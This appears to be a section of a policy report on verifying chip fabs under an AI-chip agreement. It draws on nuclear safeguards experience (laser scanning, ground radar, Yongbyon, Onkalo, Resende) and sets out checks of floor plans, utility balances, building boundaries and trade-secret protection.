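Drawings and tape measures are still the basis of design information verification (DIV), and they can reveal some hidden spaces. If the rooms and walls along one side of a building add up to several metres less than its outside length, the plan leaves out some space. This method works poorly below ground, where there is no outer wall to measure. Inspectors can also estimate a plant's capacity by comparing its footprint with those of similar plants, but Durst and colleagues call this only a rough estimate.

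A laser scanner sweeps an infrared beam around the room and records the distance to each reflecting surface. At Rokkasho, its range was 50 metres at first and later 80. A high-resolution scan usually takes less than five minutes and gives dimensions to about a millimetre.

*Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification* (Jung, Lebrun et al.) explains how inspectors use the scans. They first build a reference model of the room by scanning it from several positions, so that objects hidden from one position are visible from another. They check this model against the operator's drawings or digital design. On a later visit they scan the room again, and software calculates how far each surface has moved from its place in the reference model. The software highlights anything that has moved further than a threshold the inspector chooses, and records its position.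 The later scan can be taken from different positions and with a different model of scanner.

The method is excellent for finding changes, but it depends on the first check. If a false wall was already there when inspectors made the reference model, the wall will match the model in every later scan. The software also doesn't separate important changes from trivial ones. A new pipe and a parked trolley may both appear in red, and an inspector has to decide which one to ask about.

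**Ground-penetrating radar.** Radar can detect things that a laser misses because radio waves pass through many solid materials. An antenna sends short pulses into the floor or wall, and part of each pulse bounces back wherever the electrical properties change, such as at the edge of a cavity. The depth follows from the delay:

*depth = wave speed × delay ÷ 2*

Jung and colleagues used a wave speed of 0.12 metres per nanosecond (a billionth of a second) to process a scan of a concrete beam. At that speed, an echo that returns after 25 nanoseconds comes from 1.5 metres down.

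Inspectors using radar have to choose between depth and detail. The IAEA's equipment for scanning the ground used frequencies of 250 and 500 megahertz, while the scan of the beam used 1,500 megahertz. At the same wave speed, the wavelength is 48 centimetres at 250 megahertz and 8 centimetres at 1,500. As a rule of thumb, radar can separate two surfaces about a quarter of a wavelength apart, so surfaces less than about 12 centimetres apart would blur together at 250 megahertz. Radar at 1,500 megahertz could separate surfaces 2 centimetres apart, but its pulses fade sooner.

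The material has an even larger effect on how deep radar can reach. Jung and colleagues give a maximum depth of about 15 metres in dry sand, granite or concrete, but sometimes less than one metre in damp or clay soil. Steel also reflects radar strongly, so closely spaced reinforcing bars can hide what lies below them.

The IAEA's early experience with radar was mixed. Durst and colleagues describe a heavy unit that needed a trained technician and produced flat images that were often hard to interpret. An American laboratory later developed software that turned the echoes into 3D images, and used it to find waste drums at Hanford, a former plutonium production site. The drums were buried at shallow depth in desert soil, which is close to ideal for radar. The workshop participants wanted a realistic trial on pipes hidden in concrete walls before anyone relied on the method in a plant.

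**Infrared imaging.** An infrared camera shows differences in surface temperature. Jung and colleagues report that the IAEA's camera can detect differences of a tenth of a degree at around 30 degrees Celsius, and that warm pipework is sometimes visible through a wall. Materials also warm and cool at different rates, so one of their images, taken at the end of a sunny afternoon, shows the slabs and walls behind a building's plain exterior. An operator could defeat the camera by adding insulation or switching equipment off before a visit. Inspectors also need to find the cause of a warm patch, since an ordinary heating pipe produces one too.

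**Radiation imaging.** The 2009 workshop also considered a tool that has no use in a fab. Two American laboratories had attached a gamma-ray camera to a laser scanner to find pipes carrying radioactive material. In a test, the system located a hidden, metre-long radioactive source that stood in for an undeclared pipe. Each measurement took between 30 minutes and several hours. The test took place in an open laboratory, and background radiation in a working plant would make the task harder.

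Satellite images can confirm a plant's location and show how the site has changed. Their main advantage is that they record the past, so an inspector who arrives after a foundation has been buried can look for it in an older image, if a satellite passed over at the right time and the sky was clear.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which adapted the indoor scanner for inspectors, has also built a vehicle-mounted version to examine the outside of buildings more closely. It can map ducts and pipes between buildings, and dips in the soil that might mark a buried pipe. At the time of the workshop, its developers had demonstrated it by driving around the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, but the agency had not yet used it much.

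### Laser scanning at Onkalo

The longest published record of laser scanning for design information verification (DIV) comes from Onkalo, a repository for spent nuclear fuel that the company Posiva is building deep in bedrock in Finland. DIV matters more than usual there because inspectors will not be able to recount the fuel once Posiva has buried it. They need to know that no undeclared tunnel leads to the fuel and that no hidden chamber contains equipment for processing it.

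Scanning began in 2014, according to *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025). After Posiva excavates a section of tunnel, inspectors record it with a stationary high-precision scanner and add it to a 3D model of the repository. On later visits they scan with a mobile scanner and compare the results with the model. The paper is not an independent test, because the team that wrote it includes staff of the IAEA and the European Commission, the two bodies that inspect the site.

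A rough calculation shows why inspectors use both fixed and mobile scanners. The first five disposal tunnels at Finland's repository total about 1,700 metres, according to World Nuclear News' *First five disposal tunnels excavated at Finnish repository* (2022). If a fixed scanner needs five minutes at each position and the positions are 20 metres apart (an assumed spacing), it takes 85 scans and about seven hours, not counting the time to move it. An inspector walking at one metre a second with a mobile scanner in a backpack could cover the same distance in under half an hour. However, the mobile scanner's estimate of its own position drifts during the walk, and software has to correct for this when it aligns the data.

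In 2018 the developers demonstrated the comparison for a Euronews television report, *Nuclear inspection 3D scanner for easier checks at underground site*. They used a map several years old as the reference, and the software marked in red a tunnel and a door that were not on it. This was a fair demonstration of what the software can do, but nobody had tried to conceal the tunnel or the door. The test would have been harder if Posiva had walled off a side tunnel before the scan and left the inspectors to find it.

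Repeat visits matter because the repository can change quickly. The American Nuclear Society's *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland’s Onkalo repository* reports that a boring machine took about ten hours to drill the first fuel canister hole, which is 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres wide. A scanner can easily find a hole that size while it is open, but a scan might show nothing unusual once workers have filled it and levelled the floor.

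Onkalo is good evidence that inspectors can keep an accurate model of a growing underground site for ten years. But laser scans record only the surface of the rock. To detect a cavity behind it, inspectors would need methods such as radar or seismic measurements, which specialists have proposed for repositories.

### Too much data, and too sensitive to take home

The 2009 workshop found that the IAEA had made little use of its best equipment. The agency owned three laser scanners, all of an older model, and one of them never left Rokkasho. About 40 of its roughly 250 inspectors had trained to use the scanners, and perhaps 30 of those still worked for the agency. A new scanner cost an estimated $150,000 to $200,000, so price was probably not the main obstacle. Most design information verification (DIV) still depended on hand tools, blueprints, photographs and each inspector's experience.

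Inspectors also had trouble using the information they already had. A plant's file might contain drawings, old Polaroids and notes from earlier visits, often sealed in a cabinet far from the room being inspected. To find a change in a hall full of nearly identical pipes, an inspector had to compare an old print with the current view. Idaho National Laboratory had written software to do this with digital images. In a test on a company photograph of a centrifuge hall, the software found small, almost invisible alterations. The test was easier than a real comparison in one respect, because the altered image was a copy of the original. Two real photographs taken years apart would also differ in angle and lighting.

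Better scanning tools made it harder to protect the plant's secrets. The Rokkasho scans were almost as detailed as photographs and recorded proprietary equipment, so the owner and the Japanese authorities watched to make sure that no inspector left with a hard disk. Inspectors had to analyse the scans in their on-site office and could not take them back to Vienna. Durst and colleagues suspect that worries about controlling the data may be the real reason the IAEA had not used its scanners more widely.

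They also concluded in 2009 that the agency's need to find concealed equipment was "still largely unaddressed". Laser scanning has improved a lot since then, as the work at Onkalo shows, but mostly at recording visible surfaces rather than finding rooms behind them.

### The hidden level at Yongbyon

The IAEA faced that problem in 1992 at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre. North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force that April. In May the government declared several facilities, including a reprocessing plant it called a radiochemical laboratory. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium there in a single run in 1990.

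Inspectors took samples, and the results did not fit North Korea's account. Separated plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium shows roughly when the plutonium was separated from used fuel. The samples pointed to several separation runs over a few years. The plutonium also did not match the waste that North Korea said had come from the same fuel, so there was probably more waste somewhere, and perhaps more plutonium.

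Suspicion fell on a building, later known as Building 500, near the reprocessing plant. American satellite images taken during its construction reportedly showed two levels, with thick concrete compartments in the lower one that could have held tanks of liquid waste. They also reportedly showed trenches suitable for pipes running towards the reprocessing plant. In later images, earth covered the lower level, and the building appeared to have a single storey. Inspectors who visited in September 1992 saw only one storey, and the North Koreans denied there was anything below it.

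On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asked for a special inspection of the building and of a second suspected waste site nearby. The agency had held the power to make such inspections in Iraq but had not used it. North Korea refused, saying that both were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. The United States showed its satellite images to the IAEA's board later that month, and on 25 February the board called on North Korea to let the inspectors in.

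North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, but never allowed the special inspection. A 1994 agreement with the United States postponed the inspection issue but collapsed before the two sides got to it. North Korea expelled the remaining inspectors at the end of 2002.

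If the published descriptions are accurate, the images were strong evidence that a lower level existed but much weaker evidence of what it contained. They came from a government with its own interest in the dispute, although the IAEA's sample results gave the board a separate reason to doubt North Korea's declaration.

DIV alone could not have settled the matter. North Korea had not declared Building 500 as a nuclear facility, so inspectors had no questionnaire or floor plan to check it against. A thorough check of the declared reprocessing plant might have turned up a pipe leading out of it. A laser scan inside Building 500 in September 1992 would have produced a very accurate model of the upper storey. Radar might have shown a cavity under the floor, if North Korea had allowed it and the concrete was not too thick or full of steel. To find out whether the cavity held nuclear waste, inspectors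 would have had to drill or dig, which required North Korea's permission.

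## Checking a fab's layout for concealed rooms

A fab agreement could avoid part of the problem inspectors had at Yongbyon by requiring plans of every building on the site, including offices and warehouses. Inspectors could then compare each building with its plan, and a state that left a basement off the plans would have made a false declaration.

### What a fab would declare

Baker suggests design checks at fabs only as a possibility and does not list what a fab would declare. The IAEA's questionnaire for nuclear plants is a reasonable model, though a fab needs different entries. A concealed room has to fit inside or against the building, receive machines and wafers, and draw on the fab's supplies, so the declaration should cover everything the room would have to share with the declared fab.

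| What the fab would declare | What inspectors could compare it with |
|---|---|
| Plans of every level, including the subfab, basements and the space above the cleanroom ceiling, with wall thicknesses and floor heights | Their own measurements; builders' drawings; old satellite images |
| The function of each room and the kinds of machine in it | The machine register; the pipes and cables that enter the room |
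| Overhead wafer tracks, with every branch, lift and loading point | The track itself; the map in the software that directs the vehicles |
| Doors, hatches, shafts and lifts big enough for a machine or a crate | Openings in the walls and floors; the route that declared machines took on arrival |
| Power, water, gas, cooling and exhaust connections, down to each branch | Meters, valves and capped pipe ends in the subfab |
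| Bridges, tunnels and shared services that lead to other buildings | Both ends of each link |

Inspectors will learn most from the plans by laying one level's plan over another's. A cluster of pumps on the subfab plan, for example, should have cleanroom machines above it. If the upper plan shows an office there, inspectors have a good reason to look inside it.

Declarations need to describe room functions precisely because an operator can easily change a label such as "mature production". Patel and colleagues report, for example, that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, renamed a 17- or 18.5-nanometre process as 19 nanometres without changing the process itself. A new method of calculation had already taken the process outside American export controls. Inspectors could check a declaration more easily if it listed the kinds of machine in each room and the gases that reach it.

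Inspectors could follow the ceiling tracks along which vehicles carry pods of wafers, and note any branch that ends at a wall. The software that directs the vehicles needs a map of every place where they load and unload pods. A loading point on this map that is missing from the declared plan could serve a concealed room. A matching map doesn't rule out a concealed room, because staff could still pass pods through a hatch by hand.

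In the subfab, a pipe's label is weak evidence of what it carries. Jung and colleagues describe portable X-ray instruments that can identify most metal alloys in seconds. In one test, the technique measured 63.7 percent copper in a brass sample that contained 59 percent. That would be accurate enough to tell stainless steel from copper, so it might expose a high-purity gas line with a false label. But the instrument measures only the surface of the metal and would not help with plastic pipes.

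The fab would also have to keep its declaration up to date. American export rules already require similar paperwork for machines that companies send to certain restricted fabs under a special licence exception. In the Federal Register (2024), US officials estimated that the exception would produce 306 installation reports and 306 yearly confirmations of how customers use the machines, each taking five minutes to complete. A short form like this can record where a machine is supposed to be, but someone still has to visit the fab to check that it is there.

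### SMIC's wafer bridge

The overhead track between two SMIC fabs is the leading example of a link that may make two buildings work as one. Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis reported it in October 2024 and called it a wafer bridge. One building was used for work on advanced AI chips and was on the US Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The other was not listed and supposedly ran only older processes.

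The article's evidence for the bridge is an image from SemiAnalysis and the writers' own statement. They don't name the two fabs or include a reply from SMIC. They address whether SMIC was sharing wafers or machines only by asking whether readers believe that it wasn't.

SMIC had a motive because it was short of seven-nanometre capacity. According to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the company once expected to make hundreds of thousands of seven-nanometre wafers a month but remained in the low tens of thousands. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, still described that capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them. A few machines with spare hours in the next building would be valuable to a company with this shortage.

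Five weeks after the article, the US government issued new export rules that included a warning, Red Flag 27, about connected fabs. It applies when a customer's building has "a bridge, tunnel, or other connection" to one that produces advanced chips. The Federal Register rule treats the two buildings as a single facility unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issues an opinion that resolves the concern.

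Red Flag 27 names no company, so it doesn't confirm the report about SMIC. CSIS does think the government gave some credence to a related claim by SemiAnalysis, because the government added eight red flags to its guidance for exporters. SemiAnalysis's claim was that SMIC bought machines for 28-nanometre chips and then used them for seven-nanometre ones.

*Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024) reproduces a letter from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar. He cited the wafer-bridge report and wrote that SMIC "could easily" use such a link to move American technology between its buildings, but he offered no evidence that it had. He also called the treatment of connected fabs a loophole, without explaining why. He may have meant the opinions, since BIS can use them to treat two physically connected buildings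 as separate.

The SMIC case was an export-control dispute over which machines American companies could send to each of two buildings. Neither building was hidden, and nobody had found a secret room.

### Where the inspected boundary should run

Inspectors who could enter only the first SMIC building might count its machines correctly and still underestimate its output, because wafers could go next door for some steps and come back. The inspected site should therefore include every building that a wafer pod can reach without passing an exit that inspectors watch. A shared subfab or service tunnel should count as a connection, just as a bridge does.

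The American rule sensibly treats connected buildings as one facility until someone shows otherwise. Its exception would suit a treaty less well. BIS can clear a building by confirming that the chips made there are not advanced, but an etcher in an older line might still process wafers from the newer one. An inspectorate should ask the owner to separate the buildings physically, by removing a section of track and sealing the opening, or to accept a camera that counts pods in both directions.

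Two fabs can also cooperate without a bridge, since workers could take sealed pods across a street on a trolley. Patel and colleagues used satellite photographs to identify a cleanroom that Pengjin High-Tech was building across the street from PXW, a maker of advanced chips. PXW was on the Entity List, but Pengjin was not and could import nearly all advanced Western machines. The researchers found a similar pair in Shenzhen, where a company called Pensun had a new fab next to SMIC. The photographs are good evidence that the buildings are close together, but they can't show whether anything passes between them.

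If the boundary included every neighbour, inspectors would enter many plants that have nothing to do with AI chips. As a compromise, inspectors could carry out full design checks in connected buildings, and ask unconnected neighbours with suitable machines to share floor plans and allow occasional visits.

Wafer size could help inspectors decide which neighbouring plants to check. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains that the new rules set a presumption of denial for exports to SMIC, with case-by-case review for items used to make 200-millimetre wafers at 200-millimetre plants. Shilov, in *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China*, points out that some machines can handle both 200- and 300-millimetre wafers, but the most critical ones work only with the larger size. A neighbouring 200-millimetre plant is therefore less of a concern than a 300-millimetre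 one.

The boundary also has to keep up with new construction. Moolenaar complained that SMIC's sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen each had a different licensing policy. American controls still seem to work facility by facility. In April 2026 the think tank FDD (2026) found it unclear whether a ban affecting Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, covered more of its facilities. Patel and colleagues want officials to update the Entity List every month because companies can set up new firms faster than the rules change. A treaty that listed buildings by name would fall behind in the same way. If it defined a site by the land around the fab, any new building there would be subject to inspection from the day work started.

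### Adding up the floor area

Once inspectors have agreed on the boundary, they can check whether the declared rooms and walls fill the building. Suppose one level measures 200 metres by 100 metres, which gives it an area of 20,000 square metres and an outer wall 600 metres long. If each side really stands two centimetres further out than on the plan, the building contains this much undeclared space:

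*600 m × 0.02 m = 12 m²*

Errors in the inner walls matter more because there is so much more wall. Suppose the level has five kilometres of inner walls, and the plan shows each one as two centimetres thicker than it is:

*5,000 m × 0.02 m = 100 m²*

A building could contain 100 square metres of free space that the plan shows as solid wall, even if every declared room has exactly the right dimensions and the rooms and walls on the plan add up to the whole floor.

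An EUV scanner covers about 30 square metres, and technicians need space to work around it, so 80 square metres is a reasonable guess for a concealed bay. The 12 square metres of hidden space would not be enough, but the 100 would be. Overstating wall thickness on the plan could not hide a small production line with a 4,000-square-metre cleanroom, because every inner wall would have to be drawn 80 centimetres too thick, and anyone walking through a doorway would notice.

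Even the 100 square metres would be hard to use, because the space is scattered along five kilometres of wall. To gather it into one room, the builders would have to put other walls in the wrong places. Inspectors could detect this by adding up the widths of the rooms and walls along a straight line through the building. If half the inner walls run in each direction, a line along the 200-metre side crosses 25 walls on average. An error of two centimetres per wall would add up to half a metre. A concealed bay ten metres deep would therefore leave nine and a half metres unexplained.

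Total area is a weak check on its own, so inspectors should also compare distances along many lines throughout the building. Software can do this if inspectors join their laser scans into one model. They should also check heights. An EUV scanner needs space on several levels, so a concealed bay for one would have to be missing from the same place on each level's plan.

Honest measurements contain errors too, but most of them cancel. Suppose inspectors measure the inner walls in 1,000 sections, each five metres long. Each thickness is wrong by about two centimetres, and is as likely to be too large as too small. The area of one section is then wrong by about 0.1 square metres. Because errors in opposite directions offset each other, the typical error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of sections:

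*√1,000 × 0.1 m² ≈ 3.2 m²*

If every section is wrong in the same direction, the errors add up to 1,000 × 0.1, or 100 square metres. An operator hiding a room would need errors of this kind, but they can also have innocent causes. An inspector's laser may read slightly long, or the architect may have measured walls to the face of cleanroom panels that have a hollow space behind them. Cleanrooms also have shafts that carry air back up to the ceiling fans, and some plans may draw these as thick walls. A fab's declaration should show the shafts as spaces and give their widths.

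Inspectors can look for a consistent error by measuring wall thickness at doorways. Suppose they measure 20 walls and find at least 18 thinner than the plan shows. If honest errors were equally likely in both directions, the chance of this would be about one in 5,000. The cause could still be a drawing convention, but the operator would have to explain it.

Better instruments also help. If they limited the consistent error to two millimetres, five kilometres of inner wall could hide only ten square metres. But none of these calculations would reveal a room dug beyond the basement wall, because the areas within the declared building would still add up.

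### Comparing supplies with the declared machines

A room beyond the basement wall would still need electricity, and probably cooling, gases and exhaust. In a utility balance, inspectors compare what the site takes in with what it should need:

*unexplained use = metered supply − expected use by declared machines − expected use by the building*

Electricity is the simplest example. Suppose a fab with ten EUV scanners draws 110 megawatts, and that figure varies by about three percent, or 3.3 megawatts, from day to day because of weather, repairs and changes in production. An eleventh scanner would draw about 1.2 megawatts, which is too little to detect from a single day's reading.

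Averaging would help if the scanner started up after inspectors had begun taking readings. If each day's variation were independent, an average over 68 days would vary by about 0.4 megawatts, a third of what the scanner draws. In practice, a hot month or a new product affects many days in a row, so inspectors would need to average over a longer period. If the scanner was already running when they took their first reading, its power would be part of the normal level and averaging would not detect it.

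In that case inspectors would have to predict the fab's consumption from its list of machines. As with the walls, errors in the same direction would not cancel. If the makers' power figures were all five percent too high, the prediction would be about 5.5 megawatts too high, enough to mask the consumption of four hidden scanners. A complete hidden line drawing 11 megawatts would be much easier to detect.

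The prediction also depends on how heavily the declared machines are used. Patel and colleagues say that all advanced chip-making machines send some operating data to their makers, but that Chinese national security law prohibits American companies from sharing this data with foreign parties. A treaty would need China to allow inspectors access to the data.

Inspectors could improve the balance by metering smaller parts of the fab and by checking several supplies:

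| Supply | Extra use | What could mask it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity on one ten-megawatt branch | 12 percent for one EUV scanner | Moving declared machines to other branches |
| Ultrapure water | 7.5 percent for 3,000 extra wafers on top of 40,000 a month | More recycling, or products that need less rinsing |
| Hydrogen | 5 percent for an eleventh EUV scanner, if the first ten use half the fab's hydrogen | Changes in other processes that use hydrogen |
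| Exhaust air | 10 percent for a hidden line of 100 machines beside 1,000 declared ones | Rebalancing the fans, or inaccurate flow meters |

*These are illustrative calculations. The water row assumes the same rinsing for every wafer, and the exhaust row assumes the same airflow for every machine.*

Fabs rinse wafers between steps with ultrapure water, which has had almost all its minerals and particles removed. The amount a fab uses depends mostly on how many wafers it processes, so water consumption could reveal extra production on a declared line even when the undeclared machine itself uses no water. Hydrogen use is a more specific sign of EUV, because DUV scanners do not need hydrogen.

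A state could bypass the electricity meter with a separate cable or a generator. The scanner would still turn its power into heat, so inspectors should compare the electricity figures with the heat that the cooling system removes. Carrying away 1.2 megawatts takes about 57 litres of water a second if the water warms by five degrees. At a typical speed of two metres a second, that flow needs a supply pipe and a return pipe, each about 19 centimetres across.

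An inspector in the subfab could follow pipes that large to wherever they end. This works better than the balance for finding a single scanner, because it doesn't require knowing how much power a thousand other machines should use. The balance is more useful for detecting a complete line or deciding which part of the building to search first.

### New fabs and existing ones

Concealment is hardest while a fab is under construction, if inspectors can visit at the right times. They followed the Rokkasho plant in this way for about ten years. At a new fab, four stages would be especially useful:

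1. After excavation and before the builders pour concrete, inspectors measure the depth and edges of the hole.
2. When the frame and floors are complete but the cleanroom panels are not yet up, they scan the empty shell and count the scanner pedestals.
3. When the pipes, cables and ducts are in place but still exposed, they trace each branch to its declared end.
4. As machines arrive, they check that each one goes to its declared position.

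The scan of the empty shell is the most valuable because it records the building before anyone can put up a false wall. On later visits, inspectors can compare the finished rooms with the shell and calculate how much space lies behind the panels. Counting the pedestals would help reveal a bay planned for a secret scanner. Owners also have honest reasons to leave space for expansion, so the declaration should list empty bays, and inspectors should return to check that they are still empty.

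Most fabs would already be running when an agreement begins. Inspectors would have missed all four stages and would have to reconstruct the site's history from builders' drawings, planning and fire-safety records, and old satellite images. Contractors who worked on the site could be good witnesses, particularly if they have since left the company.

The designers of a fab built before any treaty talks had little reason to hide rooms from future inspectors. The danger is that a company could add them between the start of negotiations and the first visit. Chinese companies have responded quickly to this kind of warning. According to CSIS, Reuters reported in late July 2024 that the United States was likely to restrict HBM, and massive Chinese stockpiling had begun by early August. Building a concealed bay takes much longer than placing an order, but negotiations could last for years. Governments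 could ask for floor plans early in the talks and keep satellite images taken before the talks began.

At an existing fab, inspectors could also list every closed space big enough for a scanner bay and look into each one. Many would be air shafts, service spaces or disused rooms. Inspectors could usually look in from the subfab or through an access panel. Where neither was possible, they could ask the operator to drill a small hole for a camera.

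Some old buildings would be poor places to hide an EUV scanner. If a fab's ceilings are too low for the scanner's crane, it might need a new roof or a deeper floor, and inspectors could look for that work in satellite images and building records. A DUV scanner or a few etchers would fit much more easily.

### Clearing innocent changes

Fabs refit their production lines so often that an honest plan soon goes out of date. Suppose a fab has 1,000 machine positions and changes one in ten each year. Inspectors who visit every three months would find about 25 changes each time. When software compares two laser scans, it marks a moved machine twice, at its old position and its new one. The 25 changes could therefore produce 50 marked differences, and new pipes would add many more.

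Inspectors could remove many trivial differences by raising the software's threshold for marking a change, but that could also hide a wall that had moved by a few centimetres. They might instead use a high threshold for machines and a low one for walls, floors and ceilings.

Inspectors should look first at any change that closes off a space or adds a supply connection, since a concealed room would need both. If an etcher has moved five metres across an open cleanroom, inspectors can correct the plan and check the machine against the register. They should inspect any new partition that has a power cable running behind it on the day they find it.

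The operator could save time by logging each planned change before the work starts. Each entry would give the location, reason and expected completion date, and include a marked-up drawing. For urgent repairs, the agreement could let the operator file the entry within a few days afterwards. When inspectors found a difference, they would look for the matching entry and compare it with the contractor's invoice and delivery records.

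Delivery records can expose a false explanation. Baker quotes an IAEA report on one such case in Syria. Syria had said some material was for shielded radiation therapy rooms at hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its intended use as acid filtration. Similarly, a fab operator who said a new wall was for dust protection might struggle to explain an invoice for cooling pipes installed behind it.

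Some differences will have no log entry because somebody forgot to make one. The operator could resolve these by letting inspectors look behind a new wall or follow a new pipe to its end, and then correcting the plan. If inspectors had to leave first, they could seal the door or valve and check the seal on their next visit. Repeated mistakes would matter even if each one proved harmless, because inspectors can't find a concealed room with a plan that is usually wrong.

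Inspectors would also have to recheck rooms they had already cleared. A storeroom that was empty in March could have power, cooling and a row of etchers by September, with no change to its walls. Patel and colleagues recommend similar regular checks on how fabs use imported machines, because owners can easily change that use after installation.

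## Trade secrets, clean rooms and the cost of access

Inspectors who repeatedly check machines, walls and pipes would see much of what a chipmaker hides from its competitors. The company may have spent years learning to make five-nanometre chips with few defects, and it also holds its customers' circuit designs. If inspections put that knowledge or those designs at risk, the company will press its government to refuse the inspections.

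Nuclear negotiators faced the same worry. Baker cites a historian of the IAEA who writes that states feared industrial espionage by inspectors and still do. Japan argued for especially strict secrecy rules. Baker also cites an IAEA report that there had been no substantiated case of improper disclosure since 1970, but the agency was judging its own record, which would not include undetected spying. Baker expects that owners of chip-making machines could have similar fears.

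### What a fab would want to keep secret

| Information | Search for undeclared machines | Check of the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines the fab has | Maker, model, serial number and number of chambers | The kind of machine in each room |
| How many it has | Needed | Needed, room by room |
| The order in which wafers visit them | Not needed | Not needed |
| Their settings | Not needed, apart from usage counters | Not needed |
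| Customers' circuit designs | Not needed | Not needed |
| Output and scrap | Needed for checks on wafers | Useful for checks on water and power |

Inspectors do not need the most valuable secrets, such as recipes, which are the settings for each step, including temperature, gas flow and timing. An inspector can confirm that an etcher is in the register without knowing its recipes. The floor plan also reveals little about the order of steps, because fabs usually group similar machines together and send each wafer back to the same group many times. The electronic history of a single wafer would reveal the order, so an inspector who takes a wafer from a pod should look up its number and not read the rest of its record.

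The machine register is harder to protect because both inspections require it. A competitor who obtained it could estimate how many wafers the fab can make and which kind of machine limits its output.

A Chinese fab would also have reason to worry because its register would show the US government which American and Dutch machines had reached it despite export controls, and perhaps which ones it could not replace. A treaty could forbid governments to use the register for sanctions, but officials who had read it would still know what was in it. It would be safer for an international inspectorate to hold the register and tell other governments only whether the fab had passed.

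Companies also compare their inspection burdens with their rivals'. Baker describes how nuclear-armed governments volunteered their commercial nuclear plants for IAEA inspection, which reportedly did a lot to calm fears that inspections would disadvantage other countries' industries. A fab agreement that opened SMIC's plants but exempted Intel's would raise the same objection.

### What a cover could also hide

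The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has detailed rules for managed access during challenge inspections, which one member state can demand at a site in another. The host may remove papers from offices, cover displays and equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings instead of entering all of them. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it kept from view is unrelated to the suspected violation.

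That last duty is the most useful one for a fab agreement, because it requires the operator to offer other proof whenever it covers something. But no state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so no real dispute tested the rules in that period.

The simplest way to protect recipes at a fab is to switch off or cover the machines' screens, but this also hides the usage counter and any sign that a machine supposedly under repair is running. The operator could instead display only the page with the counter. An inspector could also check for power and cooling underneath the machine, where no recipes are visible.

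Covering the machine itself is riskier, because a sheet over an etcher could hide a fourth chamber, and a rigid panel behind the machine could hide a hatch for passing wafers through the wall. Inspections under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia used a better kind of cover. Baker describes how the host opened the front of a missile but draped the warheads in soft material, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. A fab could drape an etcher's chambers the same way, but it would have to leave the back of the machine, its serial number and its connections to the floor visible.

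A fixed route keeps visitors away from sensitive bays, and the Hexapartite compromise on centrifuge plants relies on one. In a fab, the operator could choose a route that avoids a wall with a hidden door. To prevent this, inspectors could mark every wall visible from the route on the floor plan and refuse any route that leaves a wall unmarked.

Alternatively, they could use the convention's method and choose rooms at random. Suppose a fab has 40 sensitive rooms, inspectors may enter ten on each visit, and one of the 40 contains undeclared machines. Each visit has a 25 percent chance of including that room. After eight visits with fresh random choices, the chance of having entered it at least once is:

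*1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90*

This works only for rooms on the list. A concealed room is missing from the plan, so inspectors could never draw its number.

Laser scans raise a different problem because they record everything in view. A fab could keep them in the building, as the owner of the Rokkasho plant did, on a computer sealed by both the operator and the inspectorate. Inspectors could also take home a cryptographic hash of each scan, a short string of characters calculated from the file. The hash reveals nothing about the room, but it will no longer match if someone alters the scan. The main drawback is that specialists at headquarters cannot examine the scan.

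The sealed computer could go further and report only the position and size of each difference from the last scan. This would protect the fab's trade secrets well, but the inspector would have to trust the software. An operator might have tampered with it, or persuaded the inspectorate to exclude a supposedly sensitive area that contains a new door.

Both sides should examine the software that analyzes the scans before sealing it, and inspectors should test it on every visit. An inspector could put a box of known size somewhere the operator doesn't know in advance, scan the room and see whether the software reports it. If the operator insists on excluding an area from the scan, someone should look at that area in person.

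### The screened centrifuges at Resende

Brazil's uranium enrichment plant at Resende is the best-known case of a government covering equipment that inspectors had come to see. In early 2004, while the plant was still under construction, Brazil refused to let the IAEA see all of it. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, reports that walls and coverings hid some of the equipment. Brazil admitted this and said it was protecting its own centrifuge technology.

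Brazil and the IAEA negotiated for months. During a visit in October 2004, inspectors reportedly saw the centrifuges' pipes and valves but not their other components, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). The Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact* cited a Brazilian minister as saying that a technical team had returned from 16 to 18 November to verify the plant's design. Later that month the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. He was confident it would allow "credible inspections" while protecting what was commercially sensitive.

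An IAEA spokesman later told the news agency AFP that the IAEA felt it had the access it needed, the Mail & Guardian reported. Inspectors still work at the plant. In December 2025, six IAEA inspectors and six from ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspectorate, took a course on inspecting Brazil's enrichment plants. ABACC held the second part at Resende.

Resende is good evidence that an inspectorate and a secretive plant owner can agree on a partial view and keep working together for two decades, but weaker evidence that the same compromise would work at a fab. Inspectors at an enrichment plant mainly want to know what happens to the uranium. They can measure what enters and leaves, and a change in the visible pipes would warn them of a rearrangement. The uranium accounts may still balance even if a few centrifuges behind the panel are of an unexpected type.

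Inspectors searching a fab want to find the machine itself, which a panel like those used at Resende could hide completely. A fab agreement could likewise leave connections in view while covering the technology, but the cover would have to be too small to hide an undeclared machine.

Similar disputes over access could delay fab inspections. Settling what inspectors could see at one Brazilian plant took most of 2004, even under a treaty that both sides already accepted. Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection of fabs as highly feasible within a year, which is plausible for sending people and cameras but may be too optimistic for agreeing on what inspectors can see.

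### Working inside a cleanroom

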